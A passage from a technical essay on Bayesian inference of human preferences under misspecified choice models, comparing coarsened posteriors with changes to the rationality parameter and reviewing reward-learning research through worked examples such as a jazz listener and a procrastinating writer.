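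Now suppose an app update makes switching to jazz take several taps, which lowers her log-odds by 1.5 instead of 0.5. Her log-odds are then −0.5, and she chooses jazz only 38% of the time. The misfit δ is about 0.27 nats, ten times as large as before, so setting α to 1/δ gives about 3.7. The table compares the posteriors after 10,000 choices.

| Effect of default on log-odds | Posterior | Peak and standard deviation | 95% interval for Δ | Probability that she prefers jazz |
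|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Ordinary | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 | almost 1 |
| −0.5 | Coarsened, α = 36 | 0.50 ± 0.35 | −0.18 to 1.18 | 93% |
| −1.5 | Ordinary | −0.50 ± 0.02 | −0.54 to −0.46 | almost 0 |
| −1.5 | Coarsened, α = 36 | −0.50 ± 0.35 | −1.18 to 0.18 | 7% |
| −1.5 | Coarsened, α = 3.7 | −0.50 ± 1.1 | −3.4 to 1.7 | 30% |

(With α = 3.7 the posterior is too lopsided for the normal approximation, so the interval and probability in the last row come from the exact formula.)

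If the analyst leaves α at 36, the interval misses the true value by a wide margin, and the posterior gives only a 7% probability to the correct sign. With α = 3.7, the interval contains the true value, but 10,000 choices count as fewer than four, and the posterior still favors pop. Someone who prefers pop by 0.5, and whose app has no default, would also choose jazz 38% of the time. An analyst who used α = 3.7 for her would be far too unsure of her preference, even though the model was exactly right.

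Reversals like this can also come from limited attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyzes how the Bradley–Terry model behaves when people overlook some of what they are comparing. The fit still converges to a single answer, but that answer depends partly on which pairs people compare and how often, and it can rank a worse item above a better one.

### How far the truth can fall below the peak

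The listener's case has a general version. In large samples, the coarsened density at a reward $r$ is proportional to the prior times $e^{-\alpha D_r}$, with $D_r$ the average divergence at $r$. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, where the divergence is δ, and $D_{\min}$ for the divergence at the best-fitting reward $\hat r$. With a flat prior,

$$\frac{\text{density at } r^*}{\text{density at } \hat r} = e^{-\alpha(\delta - D_{\min})} \;\ge\; e^{-\alpha\delta}$$

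because a divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal when the best-fitting reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, as it does for the listener. The bound follows directly from Miller and Dunson's large-sample theorem, but applying it to rewards is new, as are the other calculations about coarsening in this example.

The number $e^{-\alpha\delta}$ is also the probability that the random tolerance $R$ exceeds the misfit. So the ratio of the density at the truth to the density at the peak is at least the probability the analyst assigned in advance to a disturbance of that size being tolerable. With α = 36, this probability is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, for the weak default and about 1 in 18,000 for the strong default. In the ordinary analysis, where $n$ replaces α, the density at the truth is lower than at the peak by a factor of over 10¹²¹ even for the weak default.

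The bound holds for any number of options and any form of bias, even if the best-fitting reward is far from the true one. If the prior is not flat, the ratio of the prior densities multiplies the bound. But the misfit must be finite, so the model cannot give zero probability to anything the person does. A model of a perfect chooser would give zero probability to the listener playing pop. The first time she played it, the misfit at her true reward would be infinite, and no positive α would help.

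### Why this is not calibration

The bound concerns the density at one point, while coverage depends on the probability within a region. How the two relate depends on the number of unknowns. The coarsened posterior is roughly normal near its peak. With α = 1/δ, and assuming again that the best-fitting reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, the true reward lies on the contour where the density is $e^{-1}$ of its maximum. With one unknown, that contour is 1.41 standard deviations from the center and encloses 84% of the probability.

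With ten unknowns, such as a listener's preferences among eleven genres, the same contour encloses only 0.4% of the posterior probability. Nearly all of the probability lies farther out, because ten dimensions have much more space away from the peak than near it. The truth is therefore much closer to the center than a typical draw from the posterior, and the 95% region is far larger than it has to be. For $d$ unknowns, the probability inside the contour is the probability that a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom is at most 2.

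Even with one unknown, setting α = 1/δ does not produce calibrated intervals. If many listeners share the same misfit, the analyst's 80% intervals all miss the truth and his 90% intervals all contain it. As with the coin, coverage can match the stated level only if the misfits vary between listeners.

The right-hand column of the table shows the result when people's misfits follow the exponential distribution, with mean 1/α, that Miller and Dunson use for the tolerance. One might hope for calibration in this case.

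| Number of unknowns | Probability inside the truth's contour when α = 1/δ | Coverage of 95% regions when misfits are exponential with mean 1/α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 85% |
| 2 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | over 99.9% |

Coverage is correct only for two unknowns, because a normal posterior with $d$ unknowns has correct coverage when αδ is distributed as half a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is exponential only when $d$ is 2. Half a chi-squared variable has mean $d/2$, so a value of α that suits one unknown is too small for ten if the typical misfit stays the same.

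### When a small misfit means a small error

The coarsened posterior stays centered near the best-fitting reward, so its usefulness also depends on how far that reward can be from the true one. Much of the statistical theory doesn't address this distance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes a large literature proving that Bradley–Terry estimates converge to the true values when the data follow the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines what happens when they don't. It studies the single most likely reward instead of a posterior. One of its measures of the model's error is the misfit δ, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

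Their main theorem says that, under certain assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat r - r^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\delta$$

where $\hat r$ and $r^*$ are now lists of the numbers that specify each reward. If the misfit halves, so does the bound on the squared error. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log probability of every action, as a function of these numbers, to curve downward at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere.

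For large samples, curvature limits how far the best-fitting reward can be from the true reward. The divergence $D_r$ is an average of negative log probabilities plus a constant, so it curves upward at a rate of at least $c$. Its slope is zero at the best-fitting reward, so moving from there to the true reward raises it by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\hat r - r^*\|^2$. The divergence is at least zero at the best-fitting reward and equals δ at the true reward, so the rise is at most δ.

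For two options and β = 1, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, which is at least $c = 0.197$ when Δ is between −1 and 1. The bound on the squared error is 0.28 with the weak default and 2.8 with the strong default, while the actual squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25. The bound is close to the actual error in both cases, but it loosens quickly if the analyst considers more extreme rewards. If Δ can be anywhere from −5 to 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the bound for the weak default rises to 8.4, because someone with a very strong preference chooses almost the same way whether Δ is 4 or 5.

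If the curvature is about the same everywhere, the standard deviation of a posterior with α = 1/δ is proportional to the largest error the misfit could cause, and the true reward is never more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the center. A better model of the person would therefore allow a larger α and narrower intervals that still contained the true reward.

Strong log-concavity can fail even in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues give an example in which a simulated agent moves through a three-by-three grid of squares. From the central square, going up is the best move when an unknown reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. An analyst who often sees the agent go up has evidence for both ranges, and a slight bias could shift the estimate from one to the other. The exp(−αδ) bound doesn't need log-concavity, so a coarsened posterior with a suitable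 α would still keep substantial density at the true value. But the posterior would have two peaks, which its mean and standard deviation wouldn't show.

Hong and colleagues also prove that without such assumptions a tiny misfit can accompany an enormous error. In their example, a person can choose any action from 0 to 1, and the analyst observes a single action, at 1. Her true reward favors actions near 0, but she wildly overvalues a tiny interval around the observed action. Narrowing that interval can make the misfit as small as one likes, yet the analyst still infers that she favors actions near 1. Coarsening would not prevent this mistake, since with α = 36 the likelihood of a single observation is still raised to the power 36/37, which leaves it almost unchanged. More data would prevent it, because few of her later actions would fall in so narrow an interval. The researchers consider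 the construction unlikely in practice, since it places the bias at exactly the actions in the data.

### Simulated pilots and real ones

Hong and colleagues ran simulations to test whether natural biases fit the theorem or the exceptions. In three gridworlds, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated that chance and took too many risks to reach the goal. Others were short-sighted and stopped early. The analyst inferred the goal's value using a model that assumed neither bias. Small mismatches between the model and the demonstrator led to small errors, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the mismatch increased.

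The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here, the pad's horizontal position had to be inferred. Ten people played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players. As they changed the assumed model from a nearly optimal player into this imitation, the error in the inferred position shrank.

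These experiments support the theorem in settings much like the listener's, where the analyst infers one number. They are weaker evidence for it when the reward has many unknowns. The human test is also less demanding than it may seem, because each improved model was a mixture that contained more of the behaviour it had to explain. Real improvements in modelling might fix one bias and leave another.

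One simulated bias in Lunar Lander was inexperience, where demonstrators had not finished learning the game. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people whose inexperience fades. They assume that the person's estimate of the rewards converges to the truth, and that she chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to that estimate. They prove that if an analyst matches the reward to the observed choice frequencies, the analyst's average error shrinks towards zero. If they assume only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, an analyst can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee learning the sizes of the rewards.

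A fading bias can still make the ordinary posterior overconfident. Suppose the default lowers the listener's log-odds by 0.5/√*t* at the *t*-th choice. After 10,000 choices the average shift is about 0.01, less than half a posterior standard deviation. If the effect fades more slowly, as 0.5/*t*^(1/4), the average shift is about 0.07, or three standard deviations. The estimate converges on the truth in both cases, but in the second the posterior interval shrinks faster than the error.

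### When a small mistake reverses the reward

Results by two Oxford researchers, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, are less encouraging. Their first paper on the subject, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), examines which departures from a model leave the inferred reward good enough to act on. It assumes unlimited data and uses two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The stronger one requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

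The Boltzmann-rational model meets the weaker standard exactly when the person takes the best action more often than any other and never completely avoids an action. The listener with the weak default satisfies this condition, and the analyst correctly infers that she prefers jazz. With the strong default she doesn't satisfy it, and he infers the opposite. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no misspecification. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a plain-language account, describes the Boltzmann-rational model as robust to at least moderate misspecification.

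It meets the stronger standard only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst's only mistake is the value of β. Suppose there is a third genre, folk, and the listener's rewards are 2 for jazz, 1.2 for folk and 0 for pop, but a quirk of the app lowers folk's log-odds by 0.4. The analyst infers rewards of 2, 0.8 and 0, which still rank the genres correctly. But the listener prefers a full evening of folk, with an average reward of 1.2, to a shuffle of half jazz and half pop, with an average of 1. Under the inferred rewards, the shuffle is better, 1 to 0.8. A wrong β would have multiplied all the differences between rewards by the same factor, which would not have changed this comparison.

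Both standards fail if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the effects of the person's actions or about her discount factor, the number by which she multiplies a reward for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although their 2023 paper had suggested that it presumably would. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. With any error in the discount factor, however small, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one. The longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats this finding.

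### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers in the two rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be very small for rewards that rank everything in opposite orders and very large for rewards that rank everything identically. With two options, Skalse and Abate's distance is 0 if the inferred Δ has the right sign and 1 if it has the wrong one. For the listener with the weak default, the error is 0.5 by Hong and colleagues' measure and 0 by Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate's measure is suitable for choosing her next song, while Hong and colleagues' is suitable for deciding whether a jazz ticket is worth its price.

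If a listener barely prefers jazz (Δ = 0.02) and a default lowers her log-odds of choosing it by 0.04, the analyst infers −0.02, which reverses her preference. The misfit is 0.0002 nats. Hong and colleagues would count the error as negligible, but by Skalse and Abate's measure it is as large as possible. Their theorem about small changes in behaviour rests on cases of this kind. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not exclude these cases, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that cancel out and don't affect which policy is better.

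Coarsening handles near-indifference well. After a million choices, the ordinary posterior for this listener would be −0.02 ± 0.002, which makes it almost certain that she prefers pop. With α = 36, the probability that she prefers jazz is 48%, so an analyst can see that he can't tell which she prefers.

Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous, because a small error in a parameter can produce a large misfit. In a version of an example from the 2024 paper, a person can go straight to her destination, for no reward, or take a detour with a reward of 89.5 on the first step and −100 on the second. Her discount factor is 0.89, so the detour is worth 89.5 − 89 = 0.5 to her, and with β = 1 she takes it 62% of the time. The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.90. Under his model, at her true reward, the detour is worth 89.5 − 90 = −0.5 and she takes it 38% of the time. The misfit is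 0.12 nats. If the rewards are ten times as large, at 895 and −1,000, the detour is worth 5 to her and −5 under his model, and the misfit is 4.9 nats. The analyst's discount factor is still off by only 0.01, but with α = 36 the coarsened density at her true reward is now about 10⁷⁷ times lower than at the peak.

Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming a limit on the size of rewards. They prove that an error in the discount factor raises the misfit by at most an amount proportional to the error and to the largest possible reward. This guarantee is weak, because in their gridworlds, which have five actions, a goal reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 could by their formula produce a misfit of up to 500 nats. Their simulations are better evidence that ordinary discounting errors do limited harm. An analyst who sets α by judging how accurate the parameters are, without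 working out how their errors affect predicted choices, could choose a value that is far too large.

Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward, an assumption Skalse and Abate do not make. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate describe a gridworld with slippery floors, where an agent who tries to move right may also slide diagonally. One reward might give 1 for any movement to the right. Another might give −1 for moving exactly right and 2 for each diagonal slide. If the three outcomes are equally likely, both average 1 and lead to the same behaviour, so no amount of data from the slippery world can distinguish them. Coarsening does not help, because two rewards with identical predictions keep their prior odds relative to each other, whatever the value of α. On a floor with no slipping, however, the agent should go right under the first reward but not under the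 second. According to the longer paper, for the standard models this ambiguity does no harm if the reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but good results are not guaranteed in a new one.

Finally, Skalse and Abate define robustness by the worst case, so a model fails if the analyst could confuse a single pair of rewards, even if he would be right about nearly every actual person. Coverage, by contrast, is an average over people. If few people face trade-offs like the detour with its payment of 895, an interval could miss the truth for all of them and still be right about 95% of the time overall. But the same model and the same α could leave coverage far below 95% if many people regularly weigh large gains now against large losses later.

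## A person noisier than the model assumes

Suppose the jazz listener has no default to overcome but chooses carelessly, because she is usually busy with something else. Her reward difference is still Δ = 1, but her rationality level is 0.5, and the analyst assumes it is 1. Her log-odds of choosing jazz are 0.5, so she plays it 62% of the time, as often as she did with the weak default. The analyst again infers a Δ of 0.5, and the misfit is again 0.028 nats.

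Her other preferences would distinguish the two errors. A default subtracts the same amount from every comparison it affects, so it can reverse a weak preference. Carelessness of this kind halves every preference, so their order and proportions stay the same.

### A wrong noise level rescales the reward

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this in general form. They study how to choose the environments in which a person gives demonstrations, and an appendix covers people who are more or less random than the analyst assumes. Since choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, a person whose true level is β₀ looks, to an analyst who assumes β, exactly like a correctly modelled person whose reward is

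$$\tilde r = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\, r$$

provided the analyst's range of candidates includes a reward of that size. More demonstrations make him surer of the rescaled reward and never remove the error.

How much the error matters depends on how he uses the estimate. An agent that always takes the best action loses nothing. Villin and colleagues consider an agent that acts with the assumed amount of randomness, scored by its reward plus a bonus for randomness. They show that for small mismatches, its loss grows at most with the square of β₀/β − 1. (For a single choice, the loss is the misfit divided by β, so it is 0.028 for the careless listener.) The error is more serious for the assistant deciding whether to buy the jazz ticket, because it has to compare her reward with a price and would again wrongly choose the pop ticket.

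The inferred order of the rewards is sure to be correct only if the noise is the same everywhere. Suppose the listener chooses between jazz and pop at home, with β = 1, and between folk and pop while driving, with β = 0.3. If folk is worth 1.5 more to her than pop, and jazz is worth 1 more than pop, an analyst who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer an advantage over pop of 0.45 for folk and 1 for jazz, and so wrongly rank jazz above folk.

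An analyst can recover the scale by offering the person something of known value. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a procedure that estimates β from choices involving known payments, then divides it out of the reward estimate. This would work for the careless listener. Each unit of payment would shift her log-odds by 0.5, so the analyst would learn that β is 0.5 and correct her Δ to 1. It would not work for the listener with the weak default, whose log-odds would shift by 1 per unit of payment. The analyst would correctly conclude that β is 1 and still believe that Δ is 0.5.

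Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, infer rewards for robots that lack some of the demonstrator's information, such as a fruit picker with no sense of touch. They point out that tiny differences in reward can explain a nearly perfect demonstrator's choices, but larger differences are needed to explain the choices of a noisier one. The assumed noise level therefore determines the gap between the best and worst rewards, and they rescale the inferred rewards to a range chosen in advance.

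### Measuring β with known rewards

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether measuring β works better than leaving it at 1. Their simulated people moved through 10-by-10 grids of cells in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigned points to each colour. The researchers scaled the four point values so that their squares added up to 1, and spread 1,000 candidate reward functions over the space of possible values, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

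To measure β, they gave the simulated person four randomly chosen rewards that the analyst also knew, asked for feedback five times on each, and fitted β as the value that made this feedback most probable. They then asked for feedback five times on a reward that the analyst did not know, and used the fitted β to infer that reward. The feedback was a demonstration, a comparison of two paths or an emergency stop, where the person picks the moment to halt a moving robot. They scored the result by regret, which is 0 if an agent trained on the inferred reward does as well as one that knows the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

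When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β values were off by only about 0.05 on average, and regret was about the same as with the true β. For people much noisier than β = 1, the default value did significantly worse. For people more reliable than β = 1, it did about as well as the fitted value, except that the squared error in the estimated rewards was higher. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to rewards that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour. Their use of the posterior average as the reward estimate probably contributes too. The average of many unit-length rewards pointing in different directions is shorter than any of them, so a wide posterior gives an estimate that is too small even when it points the right way.

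The simulated people also had systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some judged a path mainly by its most intense moments, and some were optimists who overrated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases. For people with both, average regret on demonstrations was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for an analyst who knew exactly how the person was biased. Fitting β made no difference for optimists.

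One reason is that a measured β is useful only if it carries over from the known rewards to the unknown one. The fitted value was nearly the same for every reward when the person was short-sighted, but varied when she was an optimist. It also fails to carry over for the listener with the weak default. Her log-odds are 0.5 when her preference is 1, so an analyst who measures β on that known preference gets 0.5. If she also prefers classical music to pop by 2, with the same default, her log-odds are 1.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives a preference of 3, which is further from the true value of 2 than the 1.5 he would have inferred by leaving β at 1.

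In the human study, seven participants aged 21 to 58 each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which were displayed on the screen. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the game advanced six steps a second and a player who pressed no key kept sliding in the same direction. The researchers treated each reward in turn as unknown and fitted β on the other four, which made 35 trials. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

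The gain was clearest (p = 0.0001) when the program chose which kind of feedback to request. β then affects both how the program interprets the feedback and which request looks most informative. A very noisy demonstrator chooses among many moves, most of which reveal little, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options that differ in a revealing way. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. A program that assumes β = 1 for everything can therefore ask for demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them.

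Seven people is a small sample, and if the tests treated the 35 trials as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. The participants were also pursuing points that the researchers had assigned. People's own goals are not displayed on a screen, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving someone a known reward to pursue may be difficult outside the laboratory. (Where it is possible, the same tasks could help an analyst choose α.)

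### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues advise analysts who cannot measure β accurately to underestimate it rather than overestimate it. When they inferred rewards from short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from the fitted value, and raising it to 5 made them worse. They also support the advice with three propositions.

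According to the third, if a person makes a mistake, the probability of her choice under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If $c$ is what she chose and $c^*$ is the best option,

$$P(c \mid r^*, \beta) \le e^{-\beta\,(r^*(c^*) - r^*(c))}$$

Under the model, a listener with Δ = 1 plays pop with probability 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A few slips can therefore nearly eliminate the true reward from the posterior of an analyst who thinks the listener is very reliable.

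The second proposition is that the posterior becomes more concentrated as β rises. At β = 0, all choices are equally probable under every reward, so the posterior equals the prior. As β goes to infinity, the posterior rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best available. The proof covers these two extremes for a single choice. At intermediate values of β, and with many choices, the claim can fail, as an example below shows.

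The first proposition, which is meant to show that a low β is safe, is wrong as stated. It claims that if a person always takes the best option, her true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the analyst assumes. The proof leaves out the normalizing sum in the Boltzmann formula. If a listener with Δ = 0.5 always plays jazz, then at β = 1 each choice has a probability of 62% under Δ = 0.5 and 73% under Δ = 1, so her true reward is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. A weaker claim does hold for two options: at any positive β, her choices are more likely under rewards with the right sign than under rewards with the wrong sign.

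The practical advice has more recent support. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a fast approximate method for Bayesian inference of rewards and test its sensitivity to β in gridworlds. They tried every combination of true and assumed β from four values, ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and repeated each test 30 times. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. With more data, the pattern depended more on β itself, but slight underestimation still seemed better than overestimation. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, so the test shows that a low β helps an agent act well but is weaker evidence about whether the posterior over rewards has the right width.

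### Why coarsening is not the same as assuming more noise

A low β makes an analyst more cautious, and so does a low ζ. The two can look like the same remedy, since each makes a person's choices count for less. Start from a model with β = 1. If the analyst lowers β to $b$, the log probability of a choice $c$ becomes

$$b\, r(c) - \log \sum_{c'} e^{b\, r(c')}$$

If he keeps β at 1 and raises the likelihood to the power ζ, it becomes

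$$\zeta\, r(c) - \zeta \log \sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}$$

With $b$ = ζ, the first terms are identical and only the normalizing terms differ. In large samples, this difference determines whether the estimate changes. Lowering β models a noisier person, who would need a stronger preference to choose jazz 62% of the time, so the listener's choices become evidence of a stronger preference. Raising the likelihood to a power does not produce a model of the person, as Miller and Dunson stress, so the estimate does not change.

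With two options, a flat prior and $n$ choices, lowering β to $b$ divides both the estimate and its standard deviation by $b$. Raising the likelihood to the power ζ leaves the estimate unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √ζ. The table shows these effects for 10,000 choices, 62% of them jazz.

| Analysis | Estimate of Δ | Distance from zero, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 24 |
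| Ordinary, β = 0.5 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 24 |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 5.0 ± 0.2 | 24 |
| Coarsened, β = 1 and α = 36 | 0.50 ± 0.35 | 1.4 |

If the prior is flat and rewards can be any size, assuming a noisier listener (a lower β) only rescales the posterior over her rewards. The analyst therefore remains just as sure that she prefers jazz. With more options, the probability of every ranking also stays the same.

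If the person's carelessness is the only thing the model gets wrong, measuring β is the better remedy. It estimates the careless listener's Δ at 1.00 ± 0.04, while the coarsened posterior still peaks at half the true value. But an analyst who treats a measured β as exact can become overconfident again. An error of 0.05 in a β of 0.5, about the size of the average error in the gridworlds, moves the estimate by about 0.1, or more than two standard deviations.

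In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried treating a systematic bias as noise. They trained reward models on comparisons in which a biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four, then used the reward models to train a language model. On a large test of cognitive biases, the language model gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, with almost no difference between β = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. When a second language model judged which preferences looked biased and they lowered β for those alone, accuracy rose to 67.6%.

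The arithmetic is similar to the listener's. With three biased preferences for every sound one, the estimated reward favors the biased answer at any β shared by all the preferences. It changes sign only if a biased preference counts for less than a third as much as a sound one. A single power ζ would not change the sign, but would make the analyst less sure of it. Selective weighting can correct the estimate, but only for biases that the judge can recognize. In Horter and colleagues' tests, results improved by at most one percentage point for the four kinds of bias that the judge detected about as well as chance.

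### When the two remedies agree

If lowering β cannot reduce confidence in a ranking, something else must explain why a low β helped in the gridworlds. The reason may be that those experiments fixed the size of the reward and used little data.

When the size of Δ is fixed, a larger reward cannot compensate for a lower β. In the simplest case, as in the first coffee example, the only candidates are Δ = 1 and Δ = −1. The normalizing terms are then the same for both and cancel, so multiplying β by a fraction has the same effect as raising the likelihood to that power. After seven coffees and three teas, either halving β or raising the likelihood to the power of one half lowers the probability of Δ = 1 from 98% to 88%.

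With a range of candidates, lowering β and raising the likelihood to a power give only approximately the same result, and only while data are scarce. Suppose the prior is flat between −1 and 1 and the listener plays jazz four times out of five. The probability that she prefers jazz is 80% at β = 1. It falls to 54% if the analyst either lowers β to 0.1 or keeps β at 1 and uses a power of 0.1. The results are this close because the normalizing terms vary too little over this range to make a noticeable difference after five choices.

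With ten thousand choices and β = 0.1, the Δ that best fits the data is 5, which the prior excludes. The posterior therefore concentrates just below the prior's upper limit of 1, with more than 99% of it above 0.95. Its standard deviation is about 0.01, half of what it was at β = 1. Lowering β has made the analyst more confident, contrary to the second proposition, and has moved the estimate as high as the prior allows.

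Ghosal and colleagues worked in the first regime, with unit-length rewards and five pieces of feedback, although a demonstration contains many moves and so counts for more than a comparison. Bajgar and colleagues used a normal prior, which limits the size of rewards more gently, and also found the clearest benefit from a low β with the fewest demonstrations. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with the table above. A low β is a reasonable precaution when data are scarce and the prior constrains the scale of rewards. It cannot replace coarsening in large samples, where overconfidence is worst, because β stays fixed as the data accumulate while ζ keeps falling.

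### Tempering as a search technique

The closest existing practice comes from Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, who raise the likelihood to a fractional power and leave the prior alone. They infer rewards that depend on what has happened earlier. In one of their gridworlds, for instance, a person earns a reward for reaching the office only if she has already picked up coffee. There are millions of candidate rewards of this kind, so they search with simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate and usually keeps the improvements. It moves from candidate $R_1$ to candidate $R_2$ with probability

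$$\min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{P(\text{data}\mid R_2)}{P(\text{data}\mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T} \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right)$$

The temperature $T$ starts very high and falls to a fixed minimum. Ordinary annealing would also raise the ratio of the priors to the power 1/$T$. Topper and his co-authors apply the power to the likelihood only, because they found that the likelihood ratios were so extreme that the prior would otherwise have had almost no influence.

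They also explain why they do not assume a noisier person. They set the rationality level to 50, at which the modeled person chooses almost perfectly. They write that if the level is too low, some rewards that fit the data less well look more plausible than the true one. If it is high, even similar candidate rewards have very different likelihoods, and the search gets stuck. They therefore keep the model of a reliable person and flatten its likelihood, as coarsening does.

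The final temperatures were 200, 300 and 50 in three gridworlds, with up to 25,000, 10,000 and 30,000 recorded actions. Dividing these maximum numbers of actions by the temperatures gives what Miller and Dunson call effective sample sizes, of about 125, 33 and 600. Agents trained on the inferred rewards did as well as the noisy demonstrator in the first gridworld and better in the other two, with average rewards of 0.68 against 0.55 in the second and 2.0 against 1.37 in the third.

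Topper and colleagues chose these temperatures by trial so that the search would run smoothly and the prior would still matter, not to match an expected error in the model of the person. Their algorithm also returns only the best candidate it finds, which estimates the power posterior's peak but not its width. An analyst who wanted the width could hold $T$ at (α + *n*)/α, which is about 279 for α = 36 and 10,000 actions, and let the algorithm keep running. The candidates it visited, each counted once per visit, would then be approximately a sample from the power posterior.

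## A procrastinator, a long-term planner and a smoker

In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe three people for whom a standard model gives misleading results. Alice puts off a task she cares about, a worker spends 99 dull days on a goal she reaches on day 100, and Bob smokes but does not value smoking. Coarsening affects the three cases very differently, because coarsened odds depend on how much better one explanation predicts the person's choices than another. Compared with the right explanation, the wrong one predicts Alice's choices far better, the worker's slightly better and Bob's equally well. Steinhardt and Evans do not discuss coarsening, so the calculations that apply it to these people are new.

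### Alice waits until the last day

Alice has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 unit of reward by writing it and later receives a reward *R* for finishing it, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day if *R* were clearly above 1, and would never write it otherwise. Alice cares about the paper but doesn't write it until day nine.

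Hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience that psychologists use to explain procrastination, can produce this behaviour. In its simplest form, a person divides the value of anything *t* days away by 1 + *kt*, where *k* measures her impatience. Suppose *k* = 1, *R* = 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after she writes the paper. Writing today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, and writing tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so she decides to write tomorrow. The next morning she faces the same comparison and puts the paper off again. On the last day her only alternative is not to write it, which is worth 0, so she writes it.

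Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. One assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise and estimated the noise level along with *R*. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, the noisy-optimal model assigned a very high probability to *R* being too small to justify the effort of writing, meaning that Alice did not care about the paper. The model that allowed for discounting never assigned this a high probability. When Alice wrote the paper, the noisy-optimal estimate of *R* jumped back almost to its prior value. Under that model, only a very high noise level could explain a long wait followed by work, and the choices of a very noisy person carry little information about her reward. An assistant using this model would have been most confident in the wrong answer while a reminder could still have helped.

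A simplified version shows what coarsening would do. Suppose Alice either cares or does not, with equal prior probability, and the model fixes the noise level. The model gives her a 0.1 probability of waiting on any given day if she cares and 0.9 if she does not, so each day she waits multiplies the odds that she does not care by 9.

| Analysis after eight waits | Days the record counts for | Odds that she does not care |
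|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 43 million to 1 |
| Coarsened, α = 10 | 4.4 | 17,000 to 1 |
| Coarsened, α = 1 | 0.89 | 7 to 1 |
| Coarsened, α = 0.43 | 0.41 | 2.5 to 1 |

Coarsening helps only when the whole eight-day record counts as less than one day's evidence. The last row sets α to 1/δ. If Alice cares, the model assigns probability 0.1 to something she does every day, so the misfit over the eight days is log 10, or 2.3 nats, about 80 times the misfit of the listener with the weak default.

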